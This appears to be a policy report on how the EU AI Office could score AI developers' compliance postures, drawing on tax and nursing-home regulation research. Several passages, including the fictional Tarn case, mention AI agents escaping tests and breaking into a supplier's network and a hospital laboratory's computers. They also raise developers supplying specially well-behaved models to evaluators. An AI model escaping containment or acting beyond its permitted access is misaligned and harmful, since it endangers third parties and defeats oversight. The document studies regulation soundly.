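### A procedure in six steps

A regulator could turn answers like these into a classification as follows:

1. Officials choose one authority, one rule and one period, such as the AI Office, the duty to report serious incidents, and the first half of 2027.
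2. They gather evidence of what the company did, when it did it and who approved it. Some of the evidence should come from people the company does not control.
3. Two officials, working separately, score all five postures from 0 (no sign) to 3 (strong and repeated signs).
4. They record how confident they are in each score.
5. They show the company the evidence and the scores, and give it three weeks to reply.
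6. They revise the scores, write down what they expect the company to do next, and set a date on which the classification expires.

The five scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a developer can score high on more than one posture. Many of the taxpayers in Valerie Braithwaite's survey were both committed and resistant, and recording only one posture for each of them would have left out the other.

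Confidence needs its own column because a high score can be based on weak evidence. One anonymous complaint that a company hid a failed test might justify a 3 for game playing with low confidence, so colleagues would understand that the matter is serious if true. Officials could reserve high confidence for scores based on at least two independent sources.

In cases that may end in a fine, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) already gives a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and requires the response to be accurate and complete. The company can also see the documents in the case file, except the Commission's internal ones. An assessment of posture would probably count as internal, so the company would see it only if officials chose to share it. They have a practical reason to do so, because often only the company knows the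 innocent explanation for its conduct.

A classification should probably expire after six months. Officials should also review it when a company replaces its chief executive or the lawyer who deals with the regulator, since much of the behavior they have recorded may reflect one person's habits.

### Indicators and how to fake them

| Posture | Signs in the company's conduct | How a company could fake or disguise it |
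|---|---|---|
| Commitment | It reports bad results that no rule clearly covers, and people who object to a launch sometimes win. | It confesses to small failures and keeps quiet about a large one. |
| Capitulation | It answers on time and in full, but only what officials asked. | A game player hires an excellent compliance officer and tells her very little. |
| Resistance | It objects openly, gives reasons and lobbies for what it says in public. | It stages a dispute over principle to gain time, or praises a rule while its trade association attacks it. |
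| Disengagement | It misses deadlines without explanation, and nobody in particular is responsible for replying. | It pleads confusion or staff changes to delay an awkward answer. |
| Game playing | It claims exemptions after the event, and its readings of unclear rules nearly always save it money. | It gives way on several cheap points so that its record looks balanced. |

Response speed is easy to measure, but it can mislead because it depends partly on staffing. A company with fifty lawyers may answer within a week whatever it thinks of the regulator, while a committed start-up may need a month. It helps to compare how quickly the same company answers different questions. If it answers questions about its successful tests in two days, and questions about its failed ones on the last permitted day, a shortage of staff does not explain the difference.

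A regulator may not notice that a long answer is incomplete. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that leading commercial developers described their training data only in broad terms, while Hugging Face published detailed templates. Officials would notice the missing detail because the template shows what a developer should include. Where no template exists, they can check for omissions by asking a few questions whose answers they already know, perhaps from a customer's complaint.

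Officials could also count how often a developer reports a serious problem before they hear about it from anyone else. Suppose they learn of ten such problems in a year. The developer reported seven first, knew about two others but kept quiet, and had not noticed the last, so it disclosed seven of the nine it knew about. Reporting trivial faults as a distraction would not improve this result, because officials count only serious problems, but a developer that successfully hides a problem will still look better than it should.

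To judge a developer by its incident reports, a regulator needs to know exactly when they were filed. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice reached the AI Office and nobody told Parliament, or if OpenAI sent it after the post, though only the late notice would reflect badly on OpenAI.

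Game playing and honest disagreement are hardest to separate when a developer claims an exemption. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes during a test. Stanciuc writes that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If OpenAI or Anthropic relied on the exemption, that alone would be weak evidence of its posture. A company would reveal more if it called a test "research" when the AI Office asked about a breach and "pre-release evaluation" when the company wanted credit for careful testing.

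To help with this, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which a developer has to make a judgement, such as when to stop testing, and that each developer record what it decided and why. Officials could then compare companies and see which ones regularly differ from the rest. If one developer's decisions in ten unclear cases all favoured an earlier launch, officials would know to ask about them, though the developer might have had a good reason for each.

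A developer could also supply a specially well-behaved model for an official test. The *Implementing Act* makes this harder by letting the Commission demand any level of access that the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that engineers cannot see which questions officials ask and quietly correct the answers.

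### Who speaks for the company

The treatment of internal dissent is mostly invisible from outside, but the Code of Practice gives officials a list of people to ask. It requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility, which a report published by the European Commission on 28 October 2026 analyses in detail:

- risk oversight, usually by a committee of the board
- risk ownership, by the managers whose work creates the risk
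- support and monitoring, by people such as a chief risk officer
- assurance, by auditors who check that the rest of the system works.

These people must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report's checklist for allocating the four responsibilities is intended for companies, but officials could also use it to decide whom to question. They might ask the holder of each responsibility to describe the last launch that someone inside the company tried to delay. If the chief risk officer remembers a serious argument and the board committee has never heard of it, the objection did not reach the board.

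A company can fill all four posts with respected people and ignore them. Officials should therefore ask what each appointee has stopped, postponed or changed, and what happened to employees who objected. The Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers for a similar reason, as part of a "trust but verify" approach. But if a year passes without a complaint, employees may be content or they may be afraid to complain.

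Lobbying should carry the least weight. Companies are entitled to argue for different laws, and marking them down for it would penalize political activity. Officials can still compare a company's speeches with the amendments it proposes. When a trade association does the lobbying, they can ask each member whether it agrees. A company that opposes a rule both in public and in private is resisting openly, which is much easier to deal with than a company that praises the rule and then quietly tries to remove it.

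### Tarn's incident reports

Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, has signed the Code, and the AI Office wants to classify Tarn's posture toward incident reporting between January and June 2027.

In February a Tarn agent broke into a Belgian supplier's network during a trial with a customer. Tarn sent a full report after four days, one day before the Code's deadline. In April another agent escaped from an internal test and got into the computers of a hospital laboratory in Lyon. Tarn warned the laboratory that evening but did not tell the AI Office, which heard about it from the laboratory in May. When officials asked why, Tarn's lawyers replied that the test was research and therefore exempt. An engineer said in an interview that she had argued for reporting the breach and had moved to another team a week later.

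Two officials scored this evidence separately. After three weeks Tarn replied, and they agreed on a final score for each posture.

| Posture | Main evidence | First scores | After the reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Warned the laboratory the same evening | 1 and 1 | 1 | Medium |
| Capitulation | Met the February deadline with everything the rule clearly required | 2 and 2 | 2 | High |
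| Resistance | Disputes that the Act covers internal tests | 1 and 2 | 2 | High |
| Disengagement | None, since it answered every letter | 0 and 0 | 0 | High |
| Game playing | Claimed the exemption only after officials found out | 3 and 2 | 1 | Low |

The reply included a letter that Tarn had sent to the AI Office in January, before either breach, asking whether internal tests were exempt. Nobody at the Office had answered it. The engineer also confirmed that she had applied for her new job in March. The score for game playing did not fall to zero, because Tarn had listed the April test in a Model Report as part of its safety evaluation for an upcoming release, which is hard to reconcile with calling the test research.

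The officials wrote: "Tarn reports incidents promptly when it accepts that the rule applies. It openly disputes that the rule applies to internal tests." They estimated a 90% chance that Tarn would report its next incident at a customer's site on time, and a 40% chance that it would do so for its next internal incident. The classification expires in December. The Office still has to answer a January letter, and its reply may affect Tarn's conduct more than anything in the table.

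### How tax offices rate large companies

Tax authorities have been classifying large companies for years. In Britain, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) rates roughly 2,000 of the largest in its Business Risk Review. HMRC used to divide them essentially into low risk and all others, which put a company with one weak accounting system in the same class as a determined tax avoider. Since 2019 it has used four ratings: low, moderate, moderate-high and high.

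An HMRC official who knows the company looks first at its inherent risk, which comes from features such as size, complexity and rate of change. The official then looks at three kinds of behaviour: whether the company's systems produce correct tax returns, whether somebody senior is accountable for tax, and how the company approaches compliance, including how open it is and how aggressively it plans its taxes. The official discusses the review with the company. HMRC normally waits three years before reviewing a low-risk company again, and reviews the others every year.

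The Australian Taxation Office instead asks whether it has enough objective evidence to conclude that a company pays the right amount of tax. It calls this "justified trust". Its reviewers examine how the company governs its tax affairs, whether it has entered arrangements that the Office has publicly warned about, how it treats large or new transactions for tax purposes, and why its taxable profit differs from the profit in its accounts. They then give the company an overall assurance rating of high, medium or low.

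Neither scheme measures posture directly, although HMRC's third kind of behaviour comes close. An AI regulator could usefully follow HMRC in assessing inherent risk separately from behaviour. A developer with an extremely dangerous model may be entirely cooperative, and officials who did not separate the two would either treat it as an opponent or monitor its model too little.

The Australian scheme also guards well against ritualism. It rates tax governance in stages. Written procedures get a company only to the first stage, and to reach the last it must provide evidence that they work in practice. A regulator could rate safety frameworks the same way. The scheme's overall rating is a less suitable model, because low assurance can mean either that reviewers found a problem or that they lacked enough information, and an AI regulator would need to know which.

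There is little evidence on how well these schemes work. The Australian Taxation Office publishes the share of companies that receive each rating, but a rise in high ratings could mean that companies have improved or that their advisers have learned what reviewers like to see. Neither authority appears to have published a test of whether two teams would independently give the same company the same rating, or whether the ratings predict later breaches better than the company's past record does. No audit of an AI developer produces an answer as clear as the amount of tax a company should have paid, which tax officials can work out by auditing its return.

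### Small numbers and disagreement between officials

There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to validate its classifications by the usual statistical methods, but it could still check its predictions. If officials classified ten developers on three rules twice a year, and made one prediction from each classification, they would have 120 predictions after two years. If they gave each a probability of 80% and judged well, about 96 should come true, and the share would usually fall between about 73% and 87%. A result of 60% would show that they were overconfident. The true range would be wider, because several predictions about one company can fail for the same reason.

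Officials will also disagree with each other, probably more than the nursing-home raters did, because they have no settled standards for judging attitude. The two researchers who scored AI companies' White House promises for Wang and colleagues agreed on 76% of the answers, roughly halfway between the 50% or so expected from random guessing and perfect agreement. Judgements about attitude will probably be less consistent. If two officials' scores differ by two points or more, they should record the disagreement, since an average of 0 and 3 describes neither opinion.

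Scoring the same ten developers on the same three rules would take 120 weeks of work a year, or fewer than three full-time staff, if each official spent a week on each classification. Gathering the evidence would take much longer. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its recent expansion. The Office would have to take investigators from that group or from the 38 people who have since joined.

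### Labels that stick

An official who reads in the file that a company plays games will tend to interpret new evidence the same way. She may see a late reply as a tactic, when she would have blamed the holidays if the file had said "committed". A company with a reputation for safety could benefit from the same bias for years. To reduce the bias, at least one of the two officials could score the new evidence before seeing the old classification. The regulator could also remove the company's name, though there are so few developers that most officials would guess it.

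Publicly labeling a developer defiant would make the label harder to shed and could provoke more defiance, as labeling investors tax cheats seems to have done in Australia. The developer's cooperative employees would also lose influence to colleagues who had always said that talking to regulators was pointless. A good label creates a different problem, because once it helps to win customers, companies have more reason to fake the conduct that earns it. Some Australian companies mention their high assurance ratings in public reports.

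Regulators can criticise conduct in public without classifying the developer's posture. In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and bring their models under control, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A company can answer this blunt criticism by fixing its test environments, but it would probably find it much harder to disprove a statement about its attitude.

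If classifications were secret, though, nobody outside could tell whether officials were giving lenient scores to companies they liked or hoped to work for. The AI Office could publish its scoring rules and let the Act's scientific panel inspect a sample of classifications in confidence. It might also want to publish totals, as the Australian Taxation Office does, but Australia has over a thousand large companies, so its totals are unlikely to identify any one of them. If the AI Office announced that one of eight frontier developers had scored 3 for game playing, journalists would quickly work out which one.

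## Matching enforcement to posture

Once officials have classified a developer, they must decide how to treat it. The fullest advice comes from the Australian Taxation Office's Compliance Model and from the ninth chapter of the 2007 nursing-home book. Neither concerns AI, so applying them to developers involves some guesswork.

The Cash Economy Task Force developed the Compliance Model between 1996 and 1998, when Australia was worried about undeclared cash income and preparing a new goods and services tax. The model pairs four taxpayer attitudes with four strategies. The tax office makes things easy for those who are willing to do the right thing, and helps those who try but don't always succeed. It uses the threat of detection to deter those who don't want to comply, and uses the full force of the law against those who have decided not to.

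Tax officers should also ask what caused a breach. Braithwaite and Job, in *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model*, list ignorance, financial hardship, the cost of complying and political opposition to the tax among the possible causes. An AI developer that missed a deadline because its only compliance officer was ill may need a second compliance officer more than it needs a warning.

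Their example of escalation is an unpaid tax bill. The Office could send a reminder and then a warning letter, charge interest, impose a penalty, and perhaps finally deduct the money from a rebate. It should explain these steps in advance. If officers audit a taxpayer without telling him why or what will happen next, he may feel victimised or decide that the officers are incompetent, and stop thinking about the tax he owes.

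Braithwaite and Job limit the approach to regulators that deal repeatedly with the same people and enforce rules those people can see a moral reason for. The AI Office will deal with the same few developers for years, but they may not all see a moral reason for its rules, since some doubt the dangers the rules address.

One Australian experiment also shows how a friendly approach can go wrong. Braithwaite describes research by Vivienne Waller on tax officers' visits to used-car dealers. The stated purpose was to check the dealers' business registrations and build a working relationship. The dealers didn't believe this, because the government already had the information. The officers weren't sure whether they should also look for signs of cheating. When the tax office acted on suspicions that arose during the visits, the stated purpose looked false.

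The AI Office could make the same mistake in its technical discussions with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these discussions as "a first tool of choice" both for assessing compliance and for supporting companies' efforts. An engineer may speak much more freely if she thinks she is getting help rather than giving evidence. Officials could avoid a later dispute by explaining at the start of each meeting how they may use what they hear.

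### Praise and open questions for cooperative developers

A developer whose posture is commitment needs little enforcement, but officials can still influence it. Braithwaite and colleagues report that nursing homes improved more after visits from inspectors who gave a lot of praise, after controlling for other factors. They think praise works because inspectors don't have to give it, and because it confirms a manager's view of herself as responsible.

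They are much more critical of formal rewards. They were disappointed by all 15 of the American programmes that paid nursing homes for quality in the 1980s and 1990s. Payments give managers a reason to chase whatever the programme measures. Paying homes that improve after breaking the rules also gives managers a reason to break the rules first.

When the fictional developer Alder calls about a weakness that no rule clearly covers, an official could thank the engineer who found it and later explain what the Office did with her report. California could do the same when it acknowledges an incident report. A certificate for good behaviour would be riskier, because Corvane, the game player, would want one too.

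Capitulating companies do what officials ask, so the way officials ask matters. An official dealing with Brack could explain what a reporting rule is for and then ask, "What else have you found that you would want to know about if you were in our place?" Even when experienced nursing-home inspectors suspected that a manager was complying reluctantly, they spoke to her as if she cared about the residents, because they wanted to encourage that attitude.

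Braithwaite and colleagues also advise regulators to strengthen the position of committed people inside an organisation. The AI Office could address its questions about testing to a company's head of safety and ask her to sign the answers, which would make it harder for colleagues to leave her out. But if officials praise her too warmly, her colleagues may start to think of her as the regulator's representative.

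### A fair hearing for resisters

Directors of Australian nursing homes who resisted their inspectors were less likely to become committed if they saw the inspectors as coercive. Resisters who thought an authority had treated them fairly, or who felt that it trusted them, complied better afterwards. Braithwaite and colleagues attribute some of this to resisters winning arguments, since a director who has seen an inspector admit a mistake is more willing to give way on something else.

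Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, examined which kind of fairness matters for compliance. Inspectors had visited 341 nursing homes twice, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, and rated them against 31 standards. Directors answered questions about whether inspectors were consistent, unbiased and respectful of their rights, whether inspectors' mistakes could be corrected, and whether directors had some control over the process. Only control was associated with improved compliance.

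The questions about control covered whether directors had been able to put their point of view and whether it had made a difference. About 71% agreed that inspectors had taken notice of what they said, but only 49% thought it had influenced the ratings at the first visit. The directors answered after the second inspection, so some whose homes had just done well may have remembered the process more favorably. Still, the finding suggests that giving people a hearing is of little use if officials have already made up their minds.

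The AI Office could promise a written answer within 30 days to any developer that disputes its reading of a rule. The Office would state whether it had changed its view and why. The developer would still have to comply in the meantime. Otherwise Tarn, the fictional developer, could avoid ever running the test by raising a new objection every month. Colorado's pause in enforcement gave xAI something like a hearing, but also an open-ended delay.

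Meta already has a way to argue its case in Europe. The European Commission expects a developer that hasn't signed the Code of Practice to explain how its own measures satisfy the AI Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's. If Meta showed that one of its tests worked better than the Code's equivalent, and officials publicly accepted this, they would gain a better test and Meta might become less hostile.

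### Credible power for the disengaged

Fair treatment and trust did not improve compliance among people in the two dismissive postures, disengagement and game playing. Braithwaite and colleagues found that these people did respond to an authority's "aura of power", meaning it seemed serious and had an effective way to act. They were also the least likely to believe that an authority had this aura.

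A modest threat can reduce compliance, because it may annoy a defiant person more than it frightens him. Past a certain size, the threat is too large to defy and he gives in. This is why Braithwaite and colleagues want regulators to have severe powers, such as taking away a licence, and to be ready to use them on managers who cannot be won over. Braithwaite and Job similarly conclude that when taxpayers have cut themselves off from the Tax Office entirely, the only option left is to make it impossible for them to break the rules.

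If a developer doesn't answer the AI Office's letters, the Office could write to a named senior executive, set a short deadline and state the date it will begin proceedings. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information. Officials would not have to prove that its model was dangerous, so they could act fairly quickly.

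The Commission has started to mention its strongest powers in public. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. The warning may impress companies for a while, but they will stop believing it if the Commission responds to a serious case with only another letter.

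California cannot order a recall. English nursing-home inspectors had a similar problem. Their legal powers were weak compared with those of American inspectors, so they involved other people. If a home didn't improve, they might bring in senior officials, then write a scathing report that alarmed the bank lending to the home or the hospitals that sent it patients. California's attorney general could similarly publish a finding that a developer's insurers and business customers would read, or coordinate a case with New York.

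Disengaged staff in junior roles need a different approach. Braithwaite and colleagues thought that punishing disengaged American nurse aides would achieve nothing. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting line, and a junior engineer who has stopped reporting problems because managers ignored the last five might respond better to that than to a threat.

### Closing loopholes for game players

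A game player will probably notice when a fine is too small. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion has a one in ten chance of being caught if it breaks a rule. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so its expected fine is at most €60 million. If it stands to gain €100 million by releasing a model early, it can expect to profit from breaking the rule.

Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the fine. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a "deterrence trap", in which a fine large enough to make up for a small chance of detection would bankrupt the company and put innocent employees out of work. If officials caught the developer half the time, its expected fine would rise to €300 million without any change in the law.

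Officials can also make the rules harder to game. Braithwaite mentions a proposal by Sol Picciotto, who writes about international tax, to combine broad principles against tax avoidance with detailed rules under them. For AI, a principle might forbid developers from splitting, renaming or rescheduling a training run mainly to escape a duty. The detailed guidance could include the example of a company that stops training just below the computing threshold and resumes a month later.

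*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI start mostly with principles and become more specific over time. It argues that detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while principles are more adaptable. But principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, and regulators have limited expertise. The paper therefore calls for close oversight from the start and a rapid increase in regulators' capacity. Without these, companies' lawyers might have even more room to dispute a principle than a detailed rule.

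Enforcement cannot remove the desire to find the next loophole, so the Australian approach also includes moral argument. Braithwaite asks whether accountants and lawyers could be persuaded that tax is a good way to support a democracy. An AI regulator could try something more concrete. After Tarn's agent broke into the hospital laboratory in Lyon, for example, officials could have asked Tarn's general counsel to explain to the laboratory's staff in person why he considered the incident exempt from reporting.

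There is little evidence that this would change his mind. According to Braithwaite and Job, people who are dismissive of a tax office do not trust it and are unlikely to start. They may listen more to somebody else, and the laboratory's staff would at least not be officials. A meeting takes little enough effort to be worth trying, provided the AI Office continues its case in the meantime.

### How inspectors express disapproval

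The responses to all five postures depend partly on how officials deliver bad news. John Braithwaite's idea of reintegrative shaming means condemning what someone did while treating them as a decent person who will put it right. Stigmatising someone means treating them as a bad person.

The nursing-home researchers watched inspectors do the first of these at the meetings where the inspectors presented their findings. An inspector would announce that the food did not meet the standard, look at the kitchen manager and wait silently for him to respond. The manager would usually accept responsibility and promise to correct the problem. The inspectors then nodded, as though they had expected no less from a professional.

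*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compared three kinds of inspection team, grouped by what the inspectors believed about dealing with homes that broke the rules:

- Homes visited by teams that favoured reintegrative shaming complied significantly better afterwards.
- Homes visited by stigmatising teams got worse by about the same amount.
- Homes visited by tolerant, understanding teams fell in between.

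This is some of the best evidence that a regulator's manner matters, partly because the researchers measured compliance and not just opinions. It is also a reason not to overlook failures out of kindness. But the study measured the inspectors' beliefs, and teams were not randomly assigned to homes, so other differences between the teams or the homes may explain part of the result.

Reintegrative shaming also had no effect where a home and its inspectors had no link. An official who has spoken to the same people at Tarn every month for two years may be able to shame them into improving, but a letter from an official in Brussels whom they have never met probably won't. Regular contact also risks making officials too close to the company.

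The idea has some support outside nursing homes. *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Harris, 2007) surveyed 652 tax offenders about whether enforcement had left them feeling reintegrated or stigmatised, and reported results consistent with the idea. No one has tested it on a company with thousands of employees, where the person who feels ashamed in a meeting may have no say over the next release.

Evidence on punishment from the same nursing homes also favours attention over severity. Braithwaite and Makkai found some link between compliance and expecting to be caught, but none between compliance and the punishment expected. A follow-up by Makkai and Braithwaite found opposite reactions that the average had obscured: threats of punishment improved compliance among unemotional managers and worsened it among emotional ones. Homes whose managers felt guilty about breaches later complied better.

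Makkai and Braithwaite call it "folly" to conclude that regulators can do without penalties. Every nursing home in the study knew that the government could cut off its funding, so the results show only that expecting more punishment made little difference when some was already possible. The study also did not cover companies that gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a breach.

Inspections can improve behaviour even when penalties are trivial. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a study of American workplaces in which safety inspections seemed to reduce accidents, although the average penalty at one time was only $37. They watched 157 nursing-home inspections and concluded that inspectors often succeed just by reminding staff of something they already believe in or by showing them how to do it. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing-home trade association, who claimed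 that managers who resent a fine will take the money out of the food budget. An AI developer could pay a fine out of its testing budget, so officials who fine one should also check what happens to its safety team.

### Tests of responsive regulation

The nursing home studies tested only parts of responsive regulation. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tried to test the whole theory on Australian businesses. They asked firms how the firm and the regulator had reacted to each other during investigations.

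They tested two versions of the theory. In the "tit for tat" version, officials become tougher when a firm resists and milder when it cooperates. In the "restorative justice" version, officials try to repair the harm and the relationship through respectful discussion.

Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit-for-tat enforcement was happening. Where it did happen, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but it did not change their attitudes. Restorative treatment improved attitudes more clearly but did not change behaviour.

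These results give little support to the hope that a better attitude leads to better conduct. But they depend on firms' own accounts, and a strategy that officials rarely used was hard to test. The effect on behaviour is more useful to the AI Office than the effect on attitude, since people near a dangerous model need it to be safe whether or not its developer likes officials. A better attitude might still help in situations that no rule covers, which a survey about an investigation would miss.

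Mascini and van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, looked at the officials instead. They observed and interviewed food inspectors and surveyed them, to see whether the theory's assumptions held in practice:

- The theory assumes that officials can work out the right style for a case, but inspectors used different styles in comparable cases.
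- It assumes that they can then use that style, but obstacles often prevented them.
- It assumes that they can control how their style comes across, but businesses tended to find inspectors more coercive than they meant to be.

The gap between what inspectors intended and what businesses heard matters most for the postures. An official may think she is making a friendly inquiry while Tarn's lawyers read it as the start of a prosecution. Mätzler points out that the AI Office called its first formal letters a "Simple request for information" but that they were not as simple as the title suggested. If Tarn answers defensively, the official may record the answer as game playing, even though her own letter provoked it. She could check by phoning the company a few days later to ask what it thinks she wants.

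Officials have not always found gradual escalation workable. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that it became popular with them partly because it justified the professional freedom they wanted. That is a reason to judge the method by its results rather than its popularity with officials. The AI Office could do this fairly easily by recording its response to each breach, the result it expected and the actual result.

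### The EU's trust in signatories

The European Commission has already decided to treat developers more favourably if they adhere to the Code of Practice. It writes that these developers "benefit from increased trust" because they are transparent about how they comply with the AI Act, and it will concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code. Developers that don't adhere to it may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

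The Commission's promise of trust to signatories is limited. They have the same duties under the Act as other companies, and the Commission has not promised to exempt them from inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code and still received the formal requests described in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A company that leaves out a chapter also loses the benefit of signing for that part of the Act, so xAI, which did not sign the copyright chapter, gets no benefit on copyright.

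The Commission's reason for trusting signatories more is sensible but limited. If a developer has sent the AI Office a full safety framework and a Model Report, officials know more about it and have fewer questions to ask. That justifies trusting the documents once someone has checked them. The signature alone justifies very little extra trust, because it shows only an intention, the company can withdraw it at any time, and an indifferent company might sign just to reduce its paperwork.

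The Commission made a similar offer in 2026 for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* told companies that appearing on the public list would demonstrate "their commitment to transparent AI". The first list had more than 180 organisations, according to 高. Officials cannot know whether all of them are committed to transparency, and it was unwise to say that signing showed commitment before any of them had done anything.

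The arrangement could also antagonise a company like Meta, which may see extra questions as punishment for disagreeing with the Code. The Commission can fairly reply that it knows less about companies outside the Code, but only until such a company has explained its methods as thoroughly as the signatories have.

Basing trust on a developer's record would be fairer. Suppose the AI Office spot-checked three of a company's Model Reports, found them accurate and asked fewer follow-up questions about the fourth. A company that had not signed could earn the same treatment with equally good documents. One serious omission would end this treatment for any company, whatever it had signed. Braithwaite and colleagues suggest that outside groups should monitor any rewards a regulator gives, and the AI Office could show the Act's scientific panel why it had asked fewer questions.

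### Equal treatment under the law

Suppose Alder and Corvane each release a model with the same untested weakness, and the same harm follows. If the regulator phones Alder but fines Corvane €50 million, Corvane can complain that officials are punishing it for its attitude. The complaint is serious because companies have no legal duty to have a good attitude toward their regulator.

Officials can defend treating Alder and Corvane differently if they base the difference on conduct. Alder reported the weakness, withdrew the model and paid for the damage, while Corvane hid the problem for two months. Courts make similar distinctions when they sentence people who have confessed or compensated their victims. An apology should count for much less than repairs, because any company with a good public relations department can produce one.

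Braithwaite replies that identical treatment can also be unfair. Decisions made strictly by the manual may be consistently "ill informed" or "unreasonable". That is a good argument against rigid rules, but it does not help a company that gets a harsh official while its competitor gets a lenient one, which Mascini and van Wijk's findings suggest can happen. The AI Office could reduce the problem by publishing a normal response to each kind of breach and requiring officials to explain any departure from it in writing.

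### Companies that seem friendly

Friendly companies can capture a regulator, meaning its officials start to protect the companies' interests instead of the public's. Braithwaite and colleagues saw this happen on a small scale in the American South. Inspectors discovered that a director of nursing had invented the minutes of an infection-control meeting. The minutes discussed the condition of a resident who had died months earlier.

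The director cried, and the inspection team leader assured her that the report would not be harsh because she had been "very cooperative and helpful". At the final meeting, one of the nurse inspectors raised the false minutes anyway and waited for an explanation. The team leader broke the silence by changing the subject to the temperature of the bath water.

An AI regulator could easily do the same for a developer whose staff are charming, share its worries about AI and might one day offer its officials a job. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code, which gives them regular contact with the office that other companies lack. Cutting off such contact would be a mistake, because it is useful for explaining rules and the shaming study suggests that inspectors need some connection to have any influence.

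The nursing-home case suggests a better protection. The inspectors caught the director by comparing a document with a date of death, and her manner played no part. If the AI Office checks documents from its friendliest developers as carefully as anyone else's, it will at least find the false minutes. It could also rotate the officials who deal with each company and bar team leaders from dropping a finding unless the colleague who made it agrees.

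### More than attitude

In their 2008 article *Really Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued that regulators should respond to more than a company's compliance and attitude. They should also consider the institutions around them, how different enforcement tools interact, how well their own system is performing, and how all of these change over time.

Soares reports that, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office may therefore hesitate to fine a hostile American developer, for reasons unrelated to the developer's posture. Enforcement tools can also interfere with each other. If officials threaten a fine over an incident that a company reported voluntarily, its lawyers may advise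 against reporting the next one. Officials must also notice their own failures, such as leaving Tarn's January letter unanswered.

Supporters of responsive regulation can accept most of this. Braithwaite and colleagues also describe a "compliance trap", an idea they take from Christine Parker. A regulator without political support for its rules can be lenient and achieve nothing, or enforce them and provoke a backlash. They think American nursing-home inspectors eventually escaped the trap because politicians learned that voters would blame them for the neglect of old people. An AI regulator may similarly find it easier to use its powers after a public disaster, though that would be too late to prevent the disaster itself.

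Baldwin and Black's advice is harder to follow than an enforcement pyramid because an official with four open cases cannot reconsider the whole regulatory system before each phone call. She could handle her own cases while a separate team checks every few months whether the Office's letters, fines and meetings are working.

### When to inspect

The most important thing that attitude leaves out is how much harm a mistake could do. A simple calculation shows why.

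Suppose that an inspection costs c, and that a hazard nobody finds will cause a loss of L. The hazard exists with probability p, and an inspection would certainly find it in time. The expected loss without an inspection is p × L, so officials should inspect if

p × L > c, which means p > c/L.

If an inspection costs €1 million (c) and the loss would be €100 million (L), the threshold for inspecting is c/L, or 1%. Officials might put the chance of a hazard at 5% for a company they trust and 40% for one they distrust. Both estimates are far above 1%, so they should inspect both companies.

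A regulator would need extremely strong grounds for trusting a company to justify skipping an inspection. If the chance of a hazard is 5%, an inspection is worthwhile when the hazard would cause a loss of more than 20 times the inspection's cost. Even a committed company can design a bad test, and few officials could honestly put the chance of that below 1%.

Posture can affect the decision when less is at stake. If the loss would be only ten times the cost of checking, as it might be for a badly written summary of training data, the threshold rises to 10%. Officials could then reasonably check the distrusted company and not the other.

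They may also have enough staff for only one inspection. In the original example, inspecting the distrusted company saves an expected €40 million and inspecting the trusted one saves €5 million, so the distrusted company should come first. But if the trusted company has a more capable model that could cause a loss of €1 billion, inspecting it saves an expected €50 million, so it should come first. Officials who ranked companies by attitude alone would still inspect the distrusted company first.

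Real inspections miss things. Suppose each one has an 80% chance of finding a hazard that exists, and that a second inspection is no more likely to miss it because the first one did. The threshold rises slightly, to 1.25%, because each inspection is less useful. The chance that a hazard remains falls with every clean result:

| Clean inspections so far | Trusted company | Distrusted company |
|---|---|---|
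| None | 5% | 40% |
| One | 1.0% | 11.8% |
| Two | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Three | below 0.1% | 0.5% |

Officials should inspect every company at least once, though posture can influence how often they return. They can stop after one clean inspection of the trusted company, but should inspect the distrusted one three times.

The cost of an inspection should include the developer's costs. If an inspection delayed a launch by a month and cost the developer €200 million in sales, L would have to be €20 billion to give the same 1% threshold. Some of the disasters the AI Act is meant to prevent could be that large, but many could not. Officials could keep the cost down by inspecting models during development.

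A committed company might resent being inspected, and feeling trusted helped some resisters comply. This is less of a problem if every developer of a comparably dangerous model gets the same first inspection, because then being inspected doesn't imply suspicion. Australian inspectors visited good nursing homes as well as bad ones.

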